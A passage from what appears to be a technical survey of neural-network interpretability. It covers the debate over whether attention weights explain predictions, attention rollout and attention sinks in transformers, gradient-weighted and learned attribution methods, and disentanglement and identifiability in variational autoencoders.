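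This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. In their basic design for pairs, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise's states, so the hypothesis can affect the answer only by changing the weights. Fixing the weights at equal values therefore removes the hypothesis's influence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among the three possible answers would give. The fall proves that the weights carry necessary information, but not that the word with the highest weight is the reason for the answer. The correlations Jain and Wallace found between attention weights and gradients were no stronger on such tasks, averaging 0.20 on questions about CNN news articles.

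There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that attention shows which word the network picked when the answer to a question is in the passage, though not why it picked that word. Mohankumar and colleagues found that ordinary LSTMs tended to attend to the answer word in such cases, and that erasing its state quickly changed the answer.

### What survives of the dispute

The two sides wanted different things from an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words are responsible for an output, and they expected a faithful explanation to rule out very different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that if explanations only have to be plausible, several can coexist, and people have to judge them. But they accepted that it makes sense to expect a faithful explanation to be exclusive, and said that their own adversaries should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in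 the weights cautious.

The two sides disagree less about faithfulness than their papers' titles suggest. In a recurrent network, an attention heat map is not enough to show that the highlighted words produced the prediction, and none of the later experiments overturns this. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for individual texts are weaker evidence, because they don't show that training would ever produce them. The shuffling result is stronger because it directly measures how much a particular prediction depends on where the weights fall, without needing a rival network. For many texts, the prediction depended on this very little.

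The title *Attention is not Explanation* is still too sweeping. Attention weights agree fairly well with other measures of importance when the encoder doesn't mix information between words, and an LSTM's attention weights contain useful information about which words matter for the task. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues, in line with this evidence, that attention weights are useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers then have to confirm by intervening, for example by removing a component and observing the effect.

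### Making states and words correspond

If the problem is that states resemble one another, one solution is to make them differ, which Mohankumar and colleagues tried in two ways. Their Orthogonal LSTM removes the part of each new state that points in the average direction of the earlier states. Their Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary architecture but adds a penalty for conicity during training. On IMDb, the penalty reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08.

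The Diversity LSTM's attention was more faithful than the ordinary LSTM's by several measures. On many tasks, erasing fewer of the states with the highest weights was enough to change the decision. On Yelp reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79, and the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate program to find a short set of words sufficient for each prediction. On IMDb, these words received 76% of the attention, up from 47%.

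Accuracy usually changed little. It fell from 89.5% to 88.5% on IMDb and rose from 88.5% to 90.1% on anaemia, but it fell further on CNN questions, from 63.1% to 58.2%. The method also didn't help on every dataset. On SNLI, the correlation with gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51. The reported gain in sensitivity to shuffling is nearly automatic, because rearranging the weights changes the average more when training has forced the states apart. Making a state differ from its neighbours also doesn't guarantee that it represents its own word.

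Tutek and Šnajder addressed this second problem. A network that only has to classify a text has no reason to keep a record of each word in that word's state, so they gave it one. Their "tying" method penalizes the squared distance between the state hₜ and the embedding eₜ, the list of numbers that represents the word before the LSTM reads it:

penalty = (δ/T) × sum of ‖hₜ − eₜ‖² over all T words

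where δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version hides 15% of the words and trains the network to fill them in, alongside the main task.

On IMDb, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in an ordinary network, 43.3 points with tying and 26.5 points with the hidden-word task. Without shuffling, both methods lowered F1 by about one point, from 88.3 to 87.1 with tying and to 87.5 with the hidden-word task. On anaemia, F1 fell further with the hidden-word task, from 92.4 to 89.7. Tying also moved the scores of individual neutral words closer to the boundary between the two classes, as expected if those words aren't evidence for either class.

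Attaching the original embedding to each state hardly helped, as shuffling then lowered the IMDb score by only 14.0 points. Including the word in its state is apparently not enough if the network can still rely on information from elsewhere in the sentence. Even tying had less effect in deeper networks. In a preliminary experiment with three LSTM layers, shuffling lowered the tied network's score by 21.3 points instead of 43.3, and the ordinary network's by only 1.4. Tutek and Šnajder don't claim to have made attention reliable. Sensitivity to shuffling reduces the number of heat maps compatible with a prediction, but it doesn't show that a remaining heat map highlights the right words. Other researchers have trained networks to give little attention to words they rely on.

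Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the states as they were and added a second multiplier. Their method, task-scaling, learns a score for each word in the vocabulary that doesn't depend on the sentence:

c = sum of αₜ × score(wordₜ) × hₜ

"Dreadful" therefore gets the same score in every review, while its attention weight can vary. Across three versions, five datasets and five kinds of encoder, F1 usually stayed within 0.02 of the original or improved. The largest drop was on SST, where F1 for one version with BERT, a pretrained transformer, fell from 0.91 to 0.85.

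Chrysostomou and Aletras tested faithfulness by deleting the word ranked most important and counting how often the prediction changed. With one common type of attention, the simplest version of their method raised this figure from 8.2% to 11.8% when words were ranked by weight multiplied by gradient, but lowered it from 5.4% to 4.3% when they were ranked by weight alone. The drop is understandable, because the plain weight now omits a factor that the network uses. The method therefore improved an explanation that has to be calculated afterwards from gradients, but it did not make the attention weights, which can be read directly off the network, a better intrinsic explanation.

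The softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every word gets some attention. Sparse attention replaces it with a function that can produce zeros, which gives a much shorter list of highlighted words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether this makes attention easier to interpret on three text classification tasks. They found only a weak relationship between each word and the state at the same position, whether attention was sparse or not, and no convincing way to trace the few attended states back to a few influential words. A short list of states can be harder to interpret than a long one if each state summarizes much of the text, and their results suggest that sparsity may even make attention less useful as an explanation.

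The result may not hold for every kind of sparsity or every task. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) also found attention networks that were accurate but uninterpretable, but training methods that encourage sparsity improved interpretability in their experiments. More recently, researchers have applied sparsity to transformers, which use attention to pass information between words at every layer. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a small transformer that adds two-digit numbers. An ordinary version spreads its attention widely, while the sparse version first attends to the two digits it has to add and then, in the next layer, attends to the carried digit only if there is one.

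## What do attention maps mean in a transformer with many layers?

The recurrent networks in the 2019 dispute had a single layer of attention, so they produced one heat map per text. A transformer has many layers, and each layer has several attention heads that compute their own weights in parallel. BERT-base, for example, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for every text. Anyone who wants a single heat map has to choose one or combine them.

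A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and small patches in an image. Each token has a hidden state, and each layer updates all the states in three steps:

1. Each head turns every state into a query q, a key k and a value v, which are short lists of numbers. To find the weights for position i, it computes qᵢ · kⱼ / √d for every position j, where d is the length of the query, and applies the softmax. Positions whose keys match the query get the most weight.
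2. Each head averages the values using these weights, and the layer adds the heads' combined output to the old state. Engineers call this addition a residual connection. It is unrelated to the residual channel of a concept bottleneck.
3. A feed-forward network processes each position separately and adds its output to the state.

### Tracing a weight back to the input

Before the first layer, the state at position five represents only the fifth token. After the first layer, it also contains information from every token that position five attended to, and each later layer mixes in more. An attention weight on position five in layer ten therefore applies to a mixture of tokens, not just the fifth.

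Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each state in BERT. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own at 30% of positions. However, a simple learned mapping could still identify the original token from the last layer's state 93% of the time. The state still identifies its token even though most of its content comes from other tokens, which may be why attention maps of late layers look so easy to read.

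Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace late weights back to the input, which they called attention rollout. Take two tokens and two layers. In the first layer, position one has the weights (0.9, 0.1) on tokens one and two, and position two has the weights (0.6, 0.4). In the top layer, the position that supplies the answer has the weights (0.2, 0.8), so a heat map of that layer would highlight token two. But 60% of what position two collected came from token one. Multiplying along every path and adding up gives

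token one: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

token two: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34

so token one contributes almost twice as much. With more tokens and layers, the same calculation is a product of the layers' weight matrices.

This leaves out the residual connection, through which each position also keeps its old state. Abnar and Zuidema account for it by averaging each weight matrix W with the identity matrix I, which represents every position attending only to itself:

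A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The first-layer rows become (0.95, 0.05) and (0.3, 0.7). If the answer comes from position two, the top row becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the result is

token one: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.365

token two: 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.635

Token two is ahead again. If the answer came from position one instead, the top row would be (0.6, 0.4) and token one would get 0.69. The equal split between old and new is also an assumption. In the position-two case, token two overtakes token one once the old state's share exceeds about 29%, and the attention weights don't show what that share is.

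Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could flow from the answer back to each token. Without the residual connection, the example gives 0.8 for token one and 0.5 for token two. These needn't add up to 1, because the method calculates each token's flow separately.

They tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and compared the effect on the prediction with the token's attention ranking. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. For a larger pretrained model that classified film reviews, they compared the rankings with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. Rollout is clearly better than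 raw attention in the small model, but the second result gives little reason to trust it in bigger ones. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but explicitly to describe how attention spreads information, not how the hidden states evolve.

### Different weights with the same output

Even within one head, different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give a weighted average of 2. A heat map would highlight the middle token in the first case and the outer two in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same number.

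Brunner and colleagues proved that one can generally shift the attention weights slightly without affecting the output when the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value lists by more than one. In BERT-base these lists have 64 numbers, so any text of more than 65 tokens is long enough. With 512 tokens, there are at least 447 independent ways to make such a shift.

They therefore proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. The result can include negative numbers and needn't add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that keeps the total at 1. In the example, it turns both sets of weights into one third for each token, which removes the ambiguity but produces weights that the head never used.

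*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) weakens the result by counting alternative weights only if the head could have produced them from its own queries and keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly asked whether a trained network would ever produce Jain and Wallace's alternatives. Brunner and colleagues require only that the alternatives be positive and add up to 1. Their proof is a good reason not to read much into small differences between weights on a long text, but it doesn't make the weights arbitrary, because the head computes one definite set for any given input.

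### Large weights on small vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that a head's output is a sum of vectors αⱼf(xⱼ), where αⱼ is the attention weight on position j and f(xⱼ) is the state at that position after the head has transformed it. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, five times as long with a quarter of the weight. They therefore measured the length of αⱼf(xⱼ) instead of αⱼ alone.

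Earlier researchers had noticed that many of BERT's heads give most of their attention to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its attention weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it contributes little despite its large weights. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were similar. The separator's peak in the middle layers also largely disappears in effective attention, which subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no effect.

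A vector's length still doesn't fully measure its influence, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and a long vector can point in a direction that later layers don't use.

### Why so much attention goes to the first token

In language models that generate text from left to right, the first token usually receives the most attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and it attracts attention regardless of its meaning. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that sinks persist even when the text is a sequence of random tokens.

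The usual explanation is that the softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. On this account, the first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it, and it takes in nothing from the rest of the text, since it can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) also reports the suggestion that sinks prevent the states from mixing too much, but concludes that there is no definitive answer yet.

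*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the mechanism through Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta. The feed-forward network in the second layer raises a few numbers in the first token's state far above their normal size. Before each later step, the model rescales every state to a standard length. Because these numbers dominate the first token's state, the rescaled version is almost the same for any text, and heads can learn to attend to it. A layer near the end then cancels the huge numbers.

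*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* finds the same jump at about the same layer and takes it as the trigger for the sink. Sun and colleagues show that the two don't have to occur together. When they changed where the model rescales its states, the huge numbers disappeared but the sinks remained. They attribute the sinks mainly to the size of the attention heads and the lengths of the training texts, and think sinks help some heads focus on nearby words.

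A sink can ruin a rollout map. Suppose every later position gives the first token 60% of its attention in each layer. The residual connection halves this, so each layer moves 30% of the other tokens' share to the first token, which has 97% of the total after ten layers. Abnar and Zuidema warned that their methods would favour early tokens in models that read from left to right, and recommended correcting for this first.

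Deleting the first column of the map doesn't remove every attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that behave normally up to layer 22 and then become sinks. These secondary sinks were weak or absent in small base models and became more prominent after further training on mathematics. In models that process both images and text, sinks also form on patches with little visual information, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that some sinks carry information about the whole scene.

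Designers can deal with sinks by adding a meaningless token during training, so that real words don't have to serve as the sink. Vision transformers can use register tokens in the same way, as extra positions that don't correspond to any patch. Another option is a gate, which multiplies a head's output by a learned number so that the head can contribute almost nothing wherever its attention weights fall. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) cites one gated design whose developers call it free of attention sinks, as well as a claimed proof that softmax transformers need sinks for certain tasks. Both claims can be true if the gate serves the same function as a sink. Sun and colleagues report that they could suppress either the sinks or the huge numbers without making the model worse at predicting text.

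Removing sinks from a finished model is riskier. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that it can severely damage models that write from left to right. It does little harm to diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over many rounds and whose sinks move between rounds. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), giving a diffusion model one fixed sink token improved its performance. The damage to left-to-right models can make deletion tests misleading, because the first token can look extremely important even when its meaning has nothing to do with the answer.

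### Adding gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout produces only one map per input. If a photo shows a dog and a cat, rollout gives the same explanation for "dog" as for "cat". It also can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

Their solution is to use the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight. The version in Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, is the simpler one. For each layer it computes

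Ā = average over heads of the positive part of (gradient × attention weight)

and updates a relevance map R, which starts as the identity matrix, by adding Ā × R. For example, if one head gives a patch a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of −1, the product is negative and counts as zero. If another gives it 0.3 with a gradient of 2, the product is 0.6, and the average for the two heads is 0.3. The head with the smaller weight supplies all of the relevance.

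Chefer and colleagues tested the 2020 version, which combines gradients with a more elaborate relevance score, on ImageNet photos. They masked pixels from most to least relevant and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The area was 17.0 for their maps, 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for the last layer's attention weights. When they compared the maps with outlines of the objects, 79.7% of pixels matched, against 73.5% for rollout. This comparison is closer to a test of plausibility. The masking result is more relevant to faithfulness, though the classifier wasn't trained on masked images.

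Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether explanations get the direction of an influence right. They removed the token with the largest score and checked whether the network's confidence in its prediction changed in the direction the score implied. A positive score on a token whose removal raises confidence is a violation. In one example, a review praises the service and calls something "horrible garbage". The network predicts a negative review, and raw attention gives positive weights to both the praise and the insult because attention weights are always positive.

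They tried nine explanation methods on nine datasets. The table shows how often four variants failed.

| Score for each token | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

A 40% failure rate is poor, since guessing the direction at random would fail about half the time. The size of the gradient alone helped at least as much as its sign, which Liu and colleagues emphasize. The size doesn't indicate direction, so it must help by moving a different token to the top of the ranking. Multiplying weights by vector lengths, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, was among the worst methods on this test because lengths, like gradient sizes, are never negative.

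The text networks tested were recurrent or convolutional, with one attention layer, and the transformers answered questions about images. Gradient-weighted attention did worse on the transformers, and adding layers to the text networks increased violations for almost every method. The test also relies on removing tokens, which can produce unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues averaged over three removal methods to reduce this effect. Chefer and colleagues' rule usually did well on transformers, but it discards negative products, so its maps can't show which words counted against the answer.

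### Learning which heads to trust

A simple average over heads weights every head equally, although some heads are far more informative than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a language model that reads a report of an American football game and answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attends to the three field goal distances in the answer, while others attend to unrelated words.

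Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

score of a source = sum over all heads of θ × (attention from the answer to the source)

A source is a token or sentence in the input, and θ contains one coefficient for each head. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and made 32 altered versions of each, blocking all attention to a random subset of about half the sources. They chose the values of θ whose scores best predicted how the probability of the original answer changed. This takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times, but it only has to be done once per model.

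AT2 consistently outperformed average attention and gradients on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions and summarized news. The gap was largest on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. AT2 did about as well as a method that repeatedly deletes sources and needs at least 32 runs of the model for each new answer, but AT2 scores an answer in less than half the time of one run. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 also performed well on a small reasoning model, where the sources included the model's own written reasoning. In a separate test, keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved answers to questions that require facts from two passages.

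AT2 is both trained and evaluated on deletions, so its results are only as meaningful as deletion itself. It also predicts the effect of removing several sources by adding their scores, so it can't account for redundancy, such as when two sentences state the same fact.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. While the model is still writing, the method uses the attention of up to 1,152 heads to predict what would happen if the model couldn't see a given region. Its training examples include only cases where the final answer was correct. That may be a weakness, because people often want an explanation most when the answer is wrong, and attention may behave differently then.

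### Whether a corrected map is still intrinsic

A raw attention weight is intrinsic by Gao and colleagues' criterion, because changing it directly changes the output. The vectors αf(x) are also intrinsic, because the head adds them together, but their lengths are a summary computed afterwards. Rollout isn't intrinsic, because the network never uses the product of attention matrices that rollout computes, and Abnar and Zuidema themselves call their methods post hoc. Gradient-weighted maps and AT2 aren't intrinsic either. The maps require a backward pass that isn't used to produce the answer, and AT2 is a separate predictor that takes attention weights as input.

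Of the five conditions from Guide Labs, raw attention meets nativeness but often fails agreement, while AT2 predicts the effects of interventions fairly well but isn't part of the computation. AT2 is still the better choice for someone checking which paragraph a chatbot relied on. A developer who wants both properties has to change the network instead of the map, for example by adding a gate so that idle heads don't need a sink, or by making attention sparse as in the small addition model. Either change could make individual weights easier to interpret, but a weight in a late layer would still correspond to a mixture of tokens.

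## What can the latent variables of a generative model explain?

A heat map can mark a chair in a photograph, but it can't show whether the chair's width or its angle mattered. Latent variables might show this, because a generative model has to store such properties to draw the chair. However, a single variable may store several properties at once, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered.

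### Encoder, decoder and penalty

The standard design is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, built from two networks. It processes an image x in three steps:

1. The encoder reads x and outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each latent variable.
2. The model draws a value z = μ + σε for each variable, where ε is random noise from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
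3. The decoder turns these values into a reconstruction of x.

Training maximizes

objective = average of log p(x | z) − KL(q(z | x), p(z))

The first term is high when the reconstruction is good. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for this image, and p is the prior, the distribution that the latent variables are meant to follow before anyone sees an image. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian for each variable. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p, and for a single latent variable it equals

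½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A latent variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has zero penalty and carries no information. With μ = 2, the penalty is 2.3 if σ is 0.5 and 3.8 if σ is 0.1. Greater precision therefore raises the penalty, so it reduces the total loss only where it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the increase.

In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) multiplied the penalty by a number β, usually greater than 1. They used 5 for pictures of chairs and 250 for photos of celebrities. They hypothesized that a heavier penalty would force the model to find the most efficient description of the images, with a separate variable for each independent factor. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

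*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) gives a more specific reason why this might separate size from angle. Some factors improve the reconstruction more than others, so it helps to store them more precisely. The encoder has only one spread for each latent variable and can't represent errors that are correlated across variables, so to store size precisely and angle roughly, the model has to put them in different variables.

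One experiment tested part of this idea on dSprites, a dataset of small white shapes on a black background. A simplified model received the true factors and a limit on stored information that rose during training, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With 3.1 nats, the reconstructions showed only the position. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Since the model was given the factors, this shows which ones are worth storing first, not that a β-VAE would discover them. The model also used equal amounts of information for horizontal and vertical position, so nothing in this account would make it favor those two axes over a pair of diagonals.

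A higher β usually makes reconstructions worse, because fine detail takes a lot of information to encode. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that the objective never increases as β rises. Burgess and colleagues proposed starting with a low information capacity and raising it gradually, so that the model could add detail without mixing up the factors it had already separated.

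### Reading a variable by moving it

A latent traversal shows what a latent variable does. The user encodes an image, changes one variable in steps from −3 to 3 while keeping the others fixed, and looks at the decoded images. This range covers almost all of a standard Gaussian. In the celebrity photos, Higgins and colleagues found separate β-VAE variables for the direction of the face, emotion and hairstyle. In an ordinary VAE, the variable that turned the face also changed the emotion, the glasses and the apparent gender.

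The user still has to name each latent variable. Changing one β-VAE variable that Higgins and colleagues present as a discovered factor turns the image of an elderly man into that of a younger woman. People who saw only photos of older men and younger women might call this variable either "age" or "gender".

A traversal intervenes on the decoder by changing a latent variable, so it gives direct evidence of how the model generates images, at least near the starting image. It does not show whether the variable also corresponds to something in the process that produced the data. There is also no prediction to explain until a classifier uses the latent variables as input.

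### Why data alone can't choose the axes

Suppose that a model has two latent variables, z₁ for size and z₂ for angle, with independent standard Gaussian priors. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2) / 2π

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many samples is a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new variables have the same density. They are also independent. A second decoder can undo the rotation by computing z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and then generate the image as the first decoder did.

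The two models produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But raising u₁ by 1 raises both size and angle by 0.71, so a traversal of u₁ shows a shape that grows as it turns. Rotating the latent variables by any other angle would also give a model that data cannot distinguish from the original.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that choosing a prior that isn't rotationally symmetric doesn't solve this problem if the decoder is unrestricted. For any prior density over two or more independent variables, infinitely many transformations make each new variable depend on all the old ones while keeping the distribution the same. With uniform variables, for example, one can replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile,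 rotate, and convert back.

They conclude that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases, meaning assumptions built into the method, and that these assumptions must also suit the data. A β-VAE has such an assumption, because the encoder's separate spreads treat some axes differently from others. How well this works in practice has to be tested by experiment.

### Twelve thousand models

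Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, covering every combination of six VAE methods, seven image collections, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The random seed determines things like a model's starting parameters. The researchers knew the true factors for each image, so they could score the results.

One of the scores, DCI disentanglement, starts from how useful each latent variable is for predicting each true factor. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, give the formula for a single variable as

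D = 1 + sum of Pⱼ log Pⱼ

where Pⱼ is the share of the variable's usefulness that concerns factor j, and the base of the logarithm is the number of factors. With two factors, a variable that is equally useful for size and angle scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.53, and a variable useful only for size scores 1.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a bad setting and a good seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and a bad seed. None of the scores that can be calculated without labels, such as reconstruction error, could be used to identify the good runs reliably. Settings chosen on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and score, but only 59.3% on a different dataset.

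Most methods made the randomly drawn values z less correlated as the penalty grew, but the means μ, which users normally take as the representation, generally became more correlated. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

The experiment covers one family of methods on fairly simple images, with the same architecture and ten latent variables throughout. Even so, its result is a problem for anyone who wants explanations from an unlabelled dataset. A set of models trained with different random seeds may well include a disentangled one, but the user needs labels to identify it.

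### Labels and side information

Labels for some of the factors can resolve the ambiguity directly. In the two-variable example, the correlation with size is 1 for z₁ and 0.71 for u₁, so knowing the sizes of a modest number of shapes is enough to tell the models apart. Researchers can also use the labels to select a good training run or include them in the training objective. Labelling every factor turns the latent variables into a supervised concept layer, although Debole and colleagues found that accurate concepts can still be of poor quality in other respects.

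Other information can replace labels. In the identifiable VAE, which Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in 2020, the prior depends on an auxiliary variable, such as the time of a recording or the group an image belongs to. A model is identifiable if the data determine its latent variables, apart from harmless changes such as their order or units.

Groups help because a rotation that goes unnoticed in one group can be detected in another. Suppose that size has variance 4 and angle variance 1 in one group, and the reverse in a second group. In the first group, halving the size variable makes the cloud round, so it can then be rotated unnoticed. In the second group, the same halving gives variances of 0.25 and 4. A 45-degree rotation then produces a covariance of (4 − 0.25)/2 = 1.875, so the new variables are no longer independent. Only the original axes keep the variables independent in both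 groups.

This works only if the groups differ in the right way and someone has recorded them. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) consider even this too much supervision and restrict the decoder instead.

### Restricting the decoder

Their assumption is that each factor changes the image in its own direction. If ∂x/∂zᵢ is the list of pixel changes caused by a tiny change in factor i, then

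(∂x/∂zᵢ) · (∂x/∂zⱼ) = 0 for any two different factors

Suppose an image has three pixels, size changes them by (1, 0, 0), and angle changes them by (0, 2, 0). The dot product of these changes is zero. Rotating the latent variables by 45 degrees gives changes of (0.71, 1.41, 0) and (−0.71, 1.41, 0), whose dot product is 1.5, so the rule excludes the rotated model. If both original changes had length 1, however, the dot product would still be zero after rotation. The proof for independent factors therefore also requires that at most one factor be Gaussian, since rotating independent non-Gaussian variables makes them dependent.

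Simon and colleagues also prove a version for correlated factors, as long as every combination of values is possible and the model meets a further technical condition. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for example, but a heated room on a mountain combines high values of both.

Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, and all of them fitted the data about equally well. The unconstrained models consistently failed to recover the factors, while those trained with the extra constraint did much better and often recovered them almost perfectly. The data were designed to satisfy the assumptions, and the researchers say that how to enforce the constraint efficiently on large problems is still an open question.

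A second experiment supports Burgess and colleagues' explanation of the β-VAE. Simon and colleagues replaced the encoder's separate spreads with a more flexible distribution that can represent correlated errors, and changed nothing else. The average DCI score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of simple rendered scenes. The separate spreads, originally adopted for mathematical convenience, seem to produce much of the disentanglement usually credited to the prior.

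Simon and colleagues present their theorems as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. But the theorem of Locatello and colleagues does not apply to all methods, because it allows for the kind of assumption that Simon and colleagues make.

 

Real factors may not satisfy the assumption. For example, two lamps that light overlapping parts of a room are separate factors because each can be switched on independently, but both brighten some of the same pixels, so their effects aren't perpendicular.

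An alternative restriction, *sparsity*, favours decoders in which each latent variable affects only a few outputs. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) cites evidence that a sparsity penalty helps break the rotational symmetry of VAEs. Its own proofs identify only groups of latent variables, so a user might learn that three variables together describe position without learning what each one does.

### The same variables or the right ones?

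*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that earlier work often conflated. Statistical identifiability means that retraining a model gives the same representation, up to simple changes, while structural identifiability means that the representation matches the true factors. An explanation that changes with every retraining is hard to rely on, but getting the same explanation each time doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

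The theory covers decoders that roughly preserve distances, so that equal steps in the latent variables produce changes of similar size in the output. Separate training runs of such a model yield the same latent variables up to a rotation and a small error. Independent component analysis (ICA), a much older method that rotates variables to make them as independent as possible, can then remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Recovering the true factors also requires that they be independent and non-Gaussian, and that the real process generating the data roughly preserve distances.

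On four image collections, a plain autoencoder followed by ICA scored 0.65 for how well each variable represented only one factor, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.39 for the autoencoder without ICA. The autoencoder with ICA scored 0.40 for how well each factor was confined to one variable, below β-VAE's 0.55. Nelson and colleagues used labels to select the best models, so a user without labels should not expect scores this high.

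They also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large model trained on microscope images of cells. A classifier had to recognize cells in which scientists had disrupted a gene, and was tested on plates of cells absent from its training data. For the gene MTOR, the AUC was 0.663 with the original variables, 0.690 after standardizing them and 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation of the standardized variables gave 0.679. Every rotation contains the same information, but the choice of axes mattered because the classifier used decision trees, which split on one variable at a time. The ICA axes were more useful for this task, but nobody has established what each one means biologically.

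Even in a perfectly identified model, the latent variables can come out in a different order in each run. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) therefore matches variables across runs before combining their interpretations.

### Linear decoders

A designer can also make the path from latent variables to output simple enough to read without a traversal. Svensson and colleagues did this in 2020 for gene expression, the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. They kept a deep encoder but replaced the decoder with a linear one. In its basic form,

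score of gene g = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

with a separate baseline b and set of weights w for each gene. A fixed function can then turn the scores into valid expression levels. If z₁ has large weights for a set of genes known to be active during cell division, a biologist may reasonably read z₁ as a cell-division variable.

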